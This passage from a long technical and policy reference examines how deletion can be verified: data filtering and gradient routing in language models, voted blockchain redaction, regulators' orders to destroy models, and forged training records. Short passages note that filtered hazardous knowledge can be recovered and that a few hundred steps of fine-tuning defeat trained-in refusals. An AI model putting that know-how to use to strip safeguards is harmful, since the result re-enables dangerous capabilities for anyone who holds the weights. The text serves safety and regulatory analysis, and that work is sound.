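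Cost might become an obstacle in much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, recovery in a model 300 times as large as the biggest one tested would cost $14,000 to $24,000. That might deter a hobbyist but would be trivial for a government. This is my own extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the tested range.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each page whole. Developers of GPT-2, an early language model, found that it had picked up some basic French from English pages that contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training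 program either skipped them when it updated the weights or replaced them with a blank marker.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss on subjects far from medicine.

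Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of the unwanted subject. At the largest size, a model trained with token replacement needed 13 times as many tokens of further training to recover the subject as a model treated with RMU, but a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. That is far smaller than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so they don't contradict each other, but the tenfold advantage may not be typical.

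The studies also seem to disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, so the same amount of further training was a smaller share of it, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount.

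A model can still learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject that was filtered from its training data, despite a common worry that it can't. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, how well it learned depended on the filtering method. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and kept answering the rest. The model trained on data with filtered documents learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary requests.

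### Checking what the filter missed

Even if the provider proved that it had applied an agreed filter, a regulator would still need to know how much dangerous text the filter let through.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this on held-out labelled documents. The word list caught 98 per cent of the documents on the dangerous subject. Depending on the test set, 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it caught were on that subject, so it also discarded a lot of harmless text. Adding the classifier keeps some of that harmless text but lets through more dangerous text. Whether a miss rate of 2 per cent is acceptable depends on how much dangerous text there was. If the original collection had contained a million such documents, 20,000 would have got through, almost as many as the researchers used in their attempt to restore the knowledge.

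The 98 per cent figure also depends on the labels. Most of the labelled examples came from scientific papers. The researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to add variety, but a forum discussion might still use none of the listed terms. Rathi and Radford point to a more basic limit: their classifier detects medical content, but the aim is to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine, and some of that text contains no medical knowledge.

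An auditor with access to the filtered data could have experts read a random sample. The main training set in *Deep Ignorance* had about 375 million documents after filtering. If experts read 10,000 of them and found nothing dangerous, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most three in 10,000 were dangerous, or about 113,000 documents in the whole set. To bring that limit below 24,453, the number of papers used in the attack, the experts would have to read about 46,000 documents and find nothing dangerous. That is expensive but possible, and the auditor could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from documents that contain one listed term.

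Outsiders rarely get this access. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

A regulator can also test the finished model, but a low score is hard to interpret without an unfiltered model of the same kind. Maiwald and colleagues raise this problem for Evo 2, an open DNA model whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers improved some of its abilities by training it on the missing genomes, but nobody can say how much of the loss they recovered because there is no unfiltered Evo 2. O'Brien and colleagues could make this comparison for their own model because they trained both filtered and unfiltered versions. Each run took about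 five days on 128 H100 chips. Training a second version of a much larger commercial model would double its training bill, which would be a heavy burden.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Another approach leaves the dangerous text in the training data but controls which weights it can change. Cloud and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, gradient routing, in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025. In the simple training step from the start of this reference, every batch can move every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's change by a number from a mask M:

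w(t+1) = w(t) − η · M(B(t)) · g(w(t), B(t))

For a batch about dangerous pathogens, the mask is one for a small set of reserved weights and zero for all others, so the batch updates only the reserved weights. The developer deletes the reserved weights before releasing the model.

Gradient routing needs labels too, but labelling mistakes may do less harm. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. In gradient routing, the reserved weights already handle the subject, so they may absorb most of what the model learns from an unlabelled document. Rathi and Radford say the method promises this robustness in principle. Maiwald and colleagues mention another advantage, that one training run gives the developer two models. Vetted researchers could use the complete version while everyone else gets the reduced one. Roland and colleagues pursue this idea in *Modular pretraining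 enables access control* (2026), with language models of 50 million to 5 billion weights.

A verifier with access to the released weights can easily confirm that the reserved ones are gone. A verifier without access could rely on a zero-knowledge proof, like the one ZK-APEX uses for the weights that a phone has to set to zero. Neither check shows that the training program confined the subject to those weights. For that, the verifier has to test what remains, and gradient routing has an advantage over filtering because the complete model exists. The verifier can ask both versions the same questions and see how much the reserved weights contributed. But the complete model is also the method's main security weakness, since someone has to guard it, whereas a developer who filters the data never creates the dangerous capability.

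### Facts in a separate store

Models that keep facts in a database are a more direct counterpart to off-chain storage. Limited memory language models, which researchers proposed in 2025, train on text that contains database queries next to facts such as a person's date of birth. They are trained to write the query but not to predict the answer. When someone uses the model, it sends the query and inserts whatever the database returns. To delete a fact, the operator deletes its database entry.

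If the patient's diagnosis is in such a database, an auditor can search for it before and after the deletion, which is impossible with ordinary weights. The auditor also has to check that the diagnosis isn't in the weights, because the program that prepares the training text might have missed a sentence that mentions it, and the model would then have learned it from that sentence. Disconnecting the database and asking the model about the patient would be a sensible test, with the usual limits of testing by prompts.

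FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, separates collections of data instead of single facts. Each data owner trains its own module alongside a shared public model, without handing over the data, and the operator can include or omit a module each time the model runs. If one owner is a hospital, the rest of the system never trains on its records, so omitting its module has the same effect as exact unlearning of those records. The verifier would need evidence that the shared model and the other modules did not train on them. To delete one patient's record, the hospital would have to retrain its module, much as a provider that uses SISA retrains a single shard.

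For hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining a filtered model with a restricted database. Filtered models can use information from the prompt, so a provider could connect the database only for vetted biologists. A regulator could read the database entry by entry and check the log of who used it. This works only while the provider controls the model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can supply the documents themselves.

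## The case for collective approval, suppression and regulation

Every method described so far starts after someone has decided what to delete. The hospitals choose the entry to blank out, and the provider chooses which documents to filter. Some people think this choice deserves more attention than the proof that follows it. They want an accountable body to approve each deletion, others to be able to see that it happened, and anyone it harms to be able to contest it. Nobody can completely prove that the information is gone anyway, because a node can keep an old copy of a ledger and no test covers every prompt.

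No single work defends this whole position. Part of it comes from ledger designers who distrust secret keys, and another part comes from researchers and lawyers who doubt that unlearning can meet policy aims. Regulators have begun ordering companies to destroy models, and in the best-documented cases they have relied on the company's own word that it did so.

### A vote among miners

Bitcoin has thousands of users who come and go, and Deuber and colleagues argue that the joint computation needed to share a trapdoor among them would be far too slow. They also reject an earlier proposal in which the sender of a transaction encrypts alternative versions of it in advance and sets the rules for switching between them, because someone who posts an illegal image has no reason to prepare a clean alternative. Their own protocol has no trapdoor and lets the miners, the participants whose computation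 adds new blocks, decide whether to redact.

The protocol needs one extra field in each block header. A Bitcoin header already contains a Merkle root, a single hash computed from all the block's transactions. The new field holds a second copy of that hash, and this copy never changes. Suppose someone has written the patient's diagnosis into a Bitcoin transaction, in a field that holds up to 80 bytes of free data.

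1. The patient, or any other user, writes a replacement transaction that is identical except that the diagnosis is missing. She sends it to the network with a request that contains the hashes of both versions, and pays a fee to have the request recorded in a block.
2. The miners check the replacement. It may only remove data, the data must be of a kind that nobody can ever spend as money, and it may not remove votes on other requests.
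3. Once enough later blocks have made the request stable, voting opens for 1,024 blocks. A miner votes yes by including the hash of the request in a block that it mines.
4. If more than half of those blocks (at least 513) contain the vote, every node swaps in the replacement and computes a new Merkle root. The hash of the original transaction and the old Merkle root stay in the block.

In the hospitals' ledger, block 2 stores the value 3f9a, but block 1 hashes to b55c once the diagnosis is removed. Under this protocol, block 1 would also keep 3f9a as a record of its old state. A node that finds the mismatch checks that this old value matches the one in block 2, then looks for the removal request and rejects the chain if it got too few votes. The node also rejects a chain that still contains text the miners have voted to remove, so nobody can keep presenting the old version as valid.

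Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the vote takes

1,024 × 10 minutes = 10,240 minutes, or about 7.1 days

The request has to be stable before voting starts, and the last voting block has to be stable before the result counts. If stability means six further blocks, as Bitcoin users commonly assume, this adds about an hour before the vote and another hour after it. A week is well within the month that the GDPR normally gives a controller to respond to a request, but it is slow for removing a stolen password or an abuse image.

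The long vote makes it hard for a minority of miners to pass a redaction that the others oppose. By the binomial distribution, a group with 40 per cent of the computing power can expect about 410 votes, and has less than one chance in a billion of reaching 513. With 45 per cent, the chance is about six in 10,000, and a group that tried every week for a year would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A group with clearly more than half of the computing power would nearly always win.

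Abstentions count as votes against, so the patient's request fails if most miners ignore it, however good her reasons. Deuber and colleagues argue that honest miners have an interest in examining each request because they depend on the system's reputation. That argument is more convincing for an illegal image, which could expose every node to prosecution, than for one person's diagnosis.

Redaction requires little extra computation. Deuber and colleagues wrote a simplified version of Bitcoin in Python and tested it on chains of up to 50,000 blocks, about a year's worth. Checking a chain with 5,000 redactions took less than 3 per cent longer than checking one with none.

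### What the vote leaves in view

Ateniese and colleagues designed their chain so that a newcomer can't tell it has been edited. In Deuber and colleagues' chain, anyone can find the request for an edit, count the votes and see which transaction changed. The owner of the removed text can also prove that it was hers by hashing her own copy and comparing the result with the hash in the block. Deuber and colleagues expect this to discourage miners from removing harmless data. The same comparison exposes false claims of censorship.

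The hash that lets the patient prove ownership also lets other people test guesses about her diagnosis. The public can inspect the original text and the proposed change during the week-long vote, so her request draws attention to what she wants removed. A later vote can't correct a mistake by the miners, because the rules allow only removals.

A bigger limitation is the kind of data that a vote can remove. Deuber and colleagues say the GDPR might require removing addresses, amounts and times from a blockchain. Their proposed policy for Bitcoin leaves all of these in place, because changing a payment could invalidate later payments that depend on it. The policy therefore works much better for removing illegal files hidden in free text than for enforcing the right to erasure.

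### Control by a consortium

The hospitals are in an easier position than Bitcoin's users because they know one another and can sign a contract specifying who may approve an edit. Deuber and colleagues accept that a shared trapdoor works well in a small group of partly trusted members. But their voting protocol does not depend on mining, and they say it adapts easily to other ways of agreeing on blocks. Five hospitals could therefore vote by digital signature, finish in an afternoon, and keep the old hash as a visible mark of the edit. This looks like a better choice for them than a trapdoor because there would be no trapdoor key to steal.

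A consortium is also easier to hold responsible. The patient knows which hospitals refused her request and can complain about them to a regulator, whereas she would have little hope of identifying the miners who ignored her.

Collective approval is risky if all the members have the same interest. If the entry is evidence of a medical error, the hospitals might agree to remove it, and outsiders might have no access to the chain on which the mark appears. The contract could deal with this by giving a patients' representative a vote or an outside auditor a copy of each block header.

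### The fork after the DAO theft

The best-known collective intervention in a public ledger followed an attack on The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. Thousands of people put money into the fund in the spring of 2016. The program paid out withdrawals before it updated balances, and in June an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly. About 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, went into a second fund that the attacker controlled. The program's rules froze the money there for several weeks, which gave the community time to argue about what to do.

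Supporters of a rescue said this was plainly a theft and users had the means to reverse it. Opponents answered that the program had done what its code allowed, and that nobody could rely on a ledger if its users reversed results they disliked. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent of the vote favoured a rescue, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether.

On 20 July 2016 new software moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most miners and users installed the software. A minority refused and continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether. Both chains still exist.

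The fork changed who owned the ether but erased no blocks, so both chains still record the theft. The dispute was about whether users should intervene at all. The majority could not bind anyone, because people who disagreed could keep running the old software. A voting protocol tries to avoid such a split by having users accept the rule before any case comes up, but it still depends on users adopting that rule.

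### Why large public chains have not adopted voted redaction

No large public chain appears to have adopted the protocol. One likely reason is that adding the new header field to Bitcoin would require a fork, and users who refused to upgrade could end up on a separate chain, as happened with Ethereum. Blocks mined before the fork would still lack the field.

The political objection is probably stronger. At present, a miner ordered by a court to remove an old record can truthfully answer that no miner has the power to do so. If miners could vote to redact records, a government could order those in its territory to vote yes. A few mining pools control most of the computing power, so a few orders might decide the result. Users who value Bitcoin because no government can edit it would lose that protection.

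They would get fairly little in return. The policy covers only free data, and anyone who wants to keep the removed text can. Deuber and colleagues concede this last point and say that a user who knowingly keeps illegal data should be liable for it. Bitcoin's software already lets an operator check old blocks and then discard them. This helps operators who are worried about possessing illegal files, but someone still has to store the full chain for newcomers.

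### Removal and suppression as separate goals

A model's provider can change the weights or the filters without anyone else's approval, so for models the argument is mostly about what the law should require of providers. Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers often ask for unlearning without saying whether they want to remove training data or suppress outputs. A method that does one may not help with the other, and neither controls what people do with a model's answers.

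Successfully removing a patient's data from a model can still leave her private information exposed. A model retrained without a phone number may produce that number anyway, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user enters the patient's age and address, the model could also infer her diagnosis from what it learned about similar people, all of whom may have consented to the use of their data. A filter might block that answer, but it would not address a complaint that the company used her record without permission.

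American copyright law forbids copies that are "substantially similar" to a protected work, and courts decide this case by case. Bogen and colleagues say no program can reliably make this judgement. A picture of Spider-Man may infringe copyright in one setting and be a lawful parody in another.

Bogen and colleagues also examine a defence that a company might try if an artist sues. The company retrains its model without her picture, shows that the new model still produces something similar, and argues that her picture wasn't the cause. They reject this argument because other copies or imitations of the picture may remain in the data. If the new model produced nothing similar, that would not settle the case either, since two training runs on identical data can give models that answer the same prompt differently.

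Whether an answer is safe depends partly on who uses it. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic substance may need only one more reaction, which is harmless on its own and appears in ordinary textbooks. A model that suggests new drugs can't establish which of its molecules are safe, because that takes laboratory work and trials. Removing or suppressing information can make some dangerous answers less likely, but it can't separate harmful from harmless uses of the same answer.

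Bogen and colleagues recommend that regulators judge providers by reasonable best efforts. A provider might have to remove the specific data and suppress related outputs. If it did both, it would not face a huge fine even if the model still produced something similar. They compare the problem to building a personal computer that does everything except one forbidden thing, which nobody has managed to do.

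This standard is easier to verify than absence, because a regulator can inspect records of what the provider did. Its weakness is that providers know the most about what is feasible and have an interest in understating it. The exception for "disproportionate effort" in the draft GDPR amendments raises the same concern. A patient whose diagnosis appears in an answer would also get little comfort from learning that the company had tried to prevent it.

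### Suppression by a provider that controls access

Suppression has several advantages if people can reach a model only through the provider's service. Privacy laws often set deadlines for deletion, and a provider can add a filter much faster than it can retrain a large model. A filter can also cover information that the model infers, for which there is no document to delete. If a filter blocks too much, the provider can correct it more easily than it can restore data removed by retraining. The provider can also apply different rules to different users, for example by letting vetted biologists ask questions that it refuses from everyone else.

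Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases people actually want suppression. That is plausible for a patient who fears exposure, and for a safety team that can monitor questions and answers and close the accounts of people who keep probing.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives suppression a limited legal role. A company that trains or runs a model on personal data without consent may try to rely on "legitimate interest", which means weighing its own purposes against the effect on the people concerned. The opinion lists output filters, and later training that removes or suppresses personal data, among the measures that can reduce this effect. Whether the model still contains personal data is a separate question, and to answer it regulators have to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. A filter may therefore help a provider justify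 having the patient's data in the weights, but it can't show that the data is absent.

All of this fails once the weights are public. An output filter is part of the provider's service, so someone who downloads the weights can run them without it. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers who build on open models, such as Meta's Llama, have to add their own filters. A hospital might do that, but someone looking for the patient's diagnosis or for help with a pathogen would not. Refusals that the provider has trained into the weights remain in the downloaded copy, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to defeat such safeguards.

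A provider can't undo publication of a model's weights, so it can't tighten a filter later. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. Anyone who accepts suppression as a substitute for deletion should therefore also ask how well the provider guards its weights.

### The evidence that European regulators want

The EDPB adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024, after the Irish regulator asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data was used in training: that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only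 a company's employees can use.

The evidence is a mixture of documents and tests. Ideally, according to the EDPB, the provider's file contains:

- its risk assessments and the advice of its data protection officer
- the measures it took for each source of training data, with the web addresses
- the measures it took while designing the model and throughout its use
- the amount of training data compared with the number of weights
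- reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results

The tests might include membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat or reconstruct its training data. The opinion warns that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried.

The opinion is most useful to the patient because it requires a provider that claims anonymity to support the claim. Zhang and colleagues showed how hard it is for an outsider to prove that a commercial model trained on a particular page. If the regulator cannot confirm from the file that the provider took effective measures, it can find that the provider has failed in its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted anything.

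When a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would be enough, the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, and the technical and financial feasibility. They can order erasure even if the patient has not asked for it. The opinion does not prescribe how a company should show that it has destroyed a model.

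A company that trains a model unlawfully may still be able to keep it. If the company can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Regulators can still penalise the training itself, and the company can't just assert that the model is anonymous. But a patient who objects to the use of her record without consent may see the company keep what it gained from that record.

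### American orders to destroy models

After an order to destroy a whole model, the verifier only has to establish that the model is gone, without having to find one person's data in the weights. But the company also loses everything the model learned from everyone else's data. Bogen and colleagues think this would be an extreme response to one person's deletion request. Regulators have used such orders where a company obtained a large part of its data improperly.

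The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the American practice of ordering companies to delete algorithms to 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete any that it had derived wholly or partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users. The commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and developed facial recognition, set out the duties in more detail.

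The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with facial or other biometric data from the app's users. For each deletion, the company had to send a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep something, it had to describe what it kept and why, and swear to the deletion once that duty ended.

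The order also gives the FTC ways to check whether Everalbum obeyed it. The company had to submit a sworn compliance report after a year and keep the records needed to show that it had complied. The commission can demand further reports and documents, due within ten days, interview staff who agree, and have its investigators pose as customers. The order normally lasts 20 years. Its deletion clause does not require an outside audit, a test of the company's remaining models, or any technical proof of destruction.

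A sworn statement makes a named person liable for a false answer, and former employees or leaked documents can expose a lie years later. It is still weak evidence if the company is willing to lie and expects no one to find out, but a zero-knowledge proof can't rule out a second copy either.

The OkCupid case shows how little evidence of deletion may reach the public. In 2014 the dating site gave 3 million user photos to the AI company Clarifai, which used them to train facial recognition models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that OkCupid settled with the FTC in late March 2026 by agreeing not to misrepresent its privacy practices. On 7 April Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the commission that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of US Representative Lori Trahan that it had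 also deleted any models trained on the data.

Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Without those answers, outsiders can't compare the deleted models with any list of those that existed. Twelve years passed between the transfer and the deletion, long enough for a company to replace its models several times and build new ones on old ones.

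The FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that people view deletions of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though Law360 reports that he did not rule them out. The commission can also undo its own orders. In December 2025, according to Alston & Bird, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote product reviews, because it found the complaint legally inadequate and the order a burden on innovation. That order did not require Rytr to delete a model, but the reversal shows that a settlement may not outlast a change of policy.

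### South Korea's orders

In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2025), ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers would have enough money for their purchases in Apple's App Store. Kakao Pay had supplied the data without proper consent, sending Alipay information about some 40 million people, including Android users for whom no such estimate was needed. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and said the model had to be destroyed to address the root cause of the violations. It did not say in its announcement how Alipay had to prove the destruction, which would be hard to inspect from Seoul if the model was on computers abroad.

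Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for IAPP, regards the order as a precedent and contrasts it with Europe, where regulators had focused on the underlying data. Min also describes an April 2025 order that required the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to delete user data it had sent abroad and undergo follow-up audits. Such audits are stronger evidence of deletion than a company's statement, but the DeepSeek order covered only data that auditors can look for in a database and did not require the company to destroy a model.

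Kakao Pay challenged its own penalty in court and lost. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports that in June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court found that users' consent to identity checks and billing did not cover the scoring. The case was about consent, and the court did not decide what would count as proof that a model no longer exists.

### Who approves, who can see and who can appeal

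| Decision | Who approves it | Who can see it | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted redaction | Miners of more than half the voting blocks | Anyone | Nobody after the vote |
| Edit by a consortium | The members, under their contract | The members, and outsiders they admit | A member under the contract, or the patient through a regulator or court |
| Ethereum's 2016 fork | Everyone who installed the new software | Anyone | Nobody formally, but opponents kept the old chain |
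| Output filter | The provider | Often only the provider | The patient, through the provider and then a regulator or court |
| European erasure order | A national regulator | The parties, and the public if the regulator publishes it | The company or the patient, in court |
| FTC consent order | The commission, with the company's agreement | The public, which has 30 days to comment | The company gives up its right to go to court, but the commission can reopen the order |
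| Korean order | The regulator | The public, through an announcement | The company, in court |

On a voting ledger, every node can check that the others serve the edited chain, but no one has to give the patient reasons or hear her appeal. With a regulator, she can complain, get a decision and go to court, but neither she nor the public can watch the company destroy the weights. A regulator could make the destruction easier to verify by requiring the company to list, before deletion starts, every model trained on the data, and by sending an auditor to compare the list with the company's training logs and storage. None of the published model-deletion orders described here explicitly requires this.

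Open procedures are harder to arrange for hazardous knowledge. No individual has a right to demand its removal, so someone has to give a public body the job of approving what providers suppress. Biologists need a way to appeal when a filter blocks legitimate work. But publishing the filter's exact rules would help people get around it. The body would therefore have to examine some of the rules in confidence, and the public would have to trust its judgement.

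## Can weights or training records show which data was used?

A regulator that orders a provider to retrain a model without the patient's page may ask for a training record, which is a log of the data batches and intermediate weights from the new run. The record proves that the provider left out her page only if the page is in none of the batches, training on those batches produces the new weights, and no run that included the page could have produced the same weights.

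### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training with or without a given record can produce the same weights, so weights alone can't prove unlearning. For example, a model might have a single weight w that starts at 0 and a loss of (w − x)²/2 on each record x, so that training moves w towards the average of the records. The gradient for one record is w − x. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step subtracts a tenth of the batch's average gradient from w.

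| Batch | Gradients at w = 0 | Average gradient | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 5} | −1 and −5 | −3 | 0.3 |
| {2, 4} | −2 and −4 | −3 | 0.3 |

If 5 is the patient's record, nobody who sees only the result, 0.3, can tell whether the model trained on it. Longer training doesn't help, because both batches average 3. Two more steps on either batch take w to 0.57 and then to 0.813.

A provider that wants to avoid retraining could exploit this by keeping the old weights and training record, but replacing each batch in the record that contains the patient's page with one that moves the weights by almost the same amount. A verifier who repeated the steps would find nothing wrong. Researchers first proposed such records, under the name "proof of learning", to distinguish whoever trained a model from a thief who has only the final weights, but a provider faking a deletion has the full training record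 too.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In their definition, the starting weights and the training rule are fixed. Write U(w, B) for the weights after one update on batch B. A training record is valid with tolerance ε if every step satisfies

distance between w(t+1) and U(w(t), B(t)) ≤ ε

A dataset D′ forges D if, for every error-free record on D, someone could swap in batches from D′, leave all the weights unchanged and still have a valid record. Two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4}, treated as two single-batch datasets, are forgeable with ε = 0.

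Let H(D) be the set of all models that training on D can reach. Thudi and colleagues prove this lemma:

if D and D′ are forgeable with ε = 0, then H(D) = H(D′)

Swapping batches doesn't change the weights, so training on D and D′ can produce the same models. If D′ is the original dataset without the patient's page, then training without the page could have produced any model trained with it. If unlearning only required weights that could have come from the remaining data, the original model would already qualify and the provider wouldn't have to do anything.

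The lemma covers which models training can reach, but not how likely each one is. Exact unlearning also requires the probabilities to match, and two datasets might lead to the same model with very different probabilities. Thudi and colleagues answer that a provider who controls how batches are sampled can match the probabilities too.

Perfect forgeability is a demanding condition. For tolerances above zero, Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches make forging easier, because an average over many records varies less. If σ² measures how much the updates from single records vary, the chance that a batch of b records misses the overall average by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²). Two batches close to the overall average are also close to each other, so forgeable datasets exist for every tolerance above zero. However, the proof assumes that the provider can collect unlimited data and choose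 any batch size. With σ = 1 and ε = one in a million, the bound falls below 1 only when a batch has more than a trillion records.

Their experiment is better evidence that forging could work in practice. They used LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and looked for substitutes for batches of 1,000 images. Training on the substitutes produced weights within about 10^−6 of the recorded ones.

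Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider's only auditable claim is that it ran a particular algorithm designed to let outsiders check it. Their argument supports using the cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware described earlier, but they concede that these aren't sufficient either. A provider could run the agreed program and produce a valid proof while using batches it had chosen to imitate the deleted record.

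### Demanding an exact match

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) object to allowing a tolerance when comparing weights. Because training is deterministic when the software, hardware and random seed stay the same, a verifier who repeats a step should get exactly the recorded weights. Known forgeries only approximate the recorded weights, so an exact comparison exposes them.

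They also devised a test that can prove a step has no exact substitute within the dataset. Two batches give the same update only if the gradients of one minus those of the other sum to zero, as in the example, where 1 + 5 − 2 − 4 = 0. Trying every combination would take far too long with real data, so the test uses only the last binary digit of each number. Adding a number and subtracting it have the same effect on that digit. If no selection of records has last digits that cancel out for every weight, no exact substitute exists.

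The test works better for models with many weights, because a substitute batch has to change every weight by the same amount as the original. Suppose the small model has a second weight that learns the average of x² in the same way. The batch {1, 5} moves that weight from 0 to 1.3, while {2, 4} moves it to 1.0, so the substitution fails.

Baluta's thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), reports tests at 55 points in the training of three image classifiers, with about 62,000, 1.5 million and 5.7 million weights. No exact substitute existed among 25,600 candidate records at any of these points, although the method used by Thudi and colleagues would have counted the same steps as forgeable. The test took an average of 23 seconds for the smallest network and 2 hours 40 minutes for the largest. A forger has to replace every batch that contained the patient's page,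 so one such batch without a substitute prevents the forgery.

The thesis also shows that tiny errors grow during training. Adding the same gradients in a different order changed the result by less than 10^−13, but after five more passes through the data, the most affected weight differed by 0.003 to 0.006. A verifier who replays the whole run from the beginning could therefore notice a forged step, but one who restarts each step from the recorded weights could not, because the error wouldn't build up. Honest runs also drift apart on different machines, so drift alone doesn't show that a step was forged.

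The test also needs more weights than records, which would exclude a language model that the thesis mentions, with 220 million weights and about 365 million training documents. It covers only a forger who uses records from the dataset released for checking, not a provider that invents data or plans the deception before training. It doesn't rule out a different series of steps that ends at the same final weights.

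### How large ordinary hardware error is

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) consider an exact match unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware. Different graphics chips often add the same numbers in different orders (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

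In a study revised in 2025, Suliman and colleagues measured this error on four models. They recomputed each training step ten times and noted the largest distance from the recorded weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, this distance never exceeded about 10^−6. They also tested float16 and the less precise bfloat16, two 16-bit formats that developers use to speed up training.

| Model | Training data | Weights | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
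|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Adult (tabular data) | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10^−6 | 1.2 × 10^−4 |
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10^−6 | 6.6 × 10^−5 |
| Transformer | IMDB (film reviews) | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10^−5 | Not given |
| VGGmini | CIFAR10 (small pictures) | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10^−5 | 6.0 × 10^−4 |

They then compared these errors with those of published forging methods. In 32-bit arithmetic and float16, when a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged step missed the recorded weights by at least 10,000 times the largest hardware error. In bfloat16, the factor was about 100. A verifier who has measured the hardware error would easily reject such records.

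The margin is less reliable when the forger has to replace only one record in a large batch, because the other records dominate the average. The forged step's error then ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the hardware error, depending on the record and the stage of training. The error was smallest for records on which the model already had a low loss, since these hardly move the weights. In bfloat16, with one record in a batch of 100 replaced, it was sometimes no larger than the error of an honest recomputation.

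A forger has to succeed every time the run used the record, including early in training, when losses are high. This helps the verifier if the run made many passes through the data. Unfortunately, the patient's case resembles the exceptions, because she wants only one page removed and developers of large language models commonly use bfloat16, very large batches and few passes through most of the data. The largest model in these tests had fewer than 6 million weights, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

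The verifier also has to choose how much error to tolerate. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures an error of 10^−8 on an RTX 4090 chip and sets the limit there. An honest record from an older Tesla V100 can differ by 10^−6, so it would fail. A looser limit would accept that record but also more forgeries. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* proposes that the provider give the auditor extra information that removes the effects of the hardware, which would allow a stricter limit.

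Better forgeries may still be possible. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected classifier, two different records can't give the same gradient if each is the only record in its batch. With larger batches, infinitely many exact substitutes can exist, but they may not be valid data. An image, for instance, needs whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. The researchers know of no efficient way to find valid substitutes and suspect there may not be one.

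Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare substitutes are. They consider all possible records whose gradient lies within ε of a target, and show that the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

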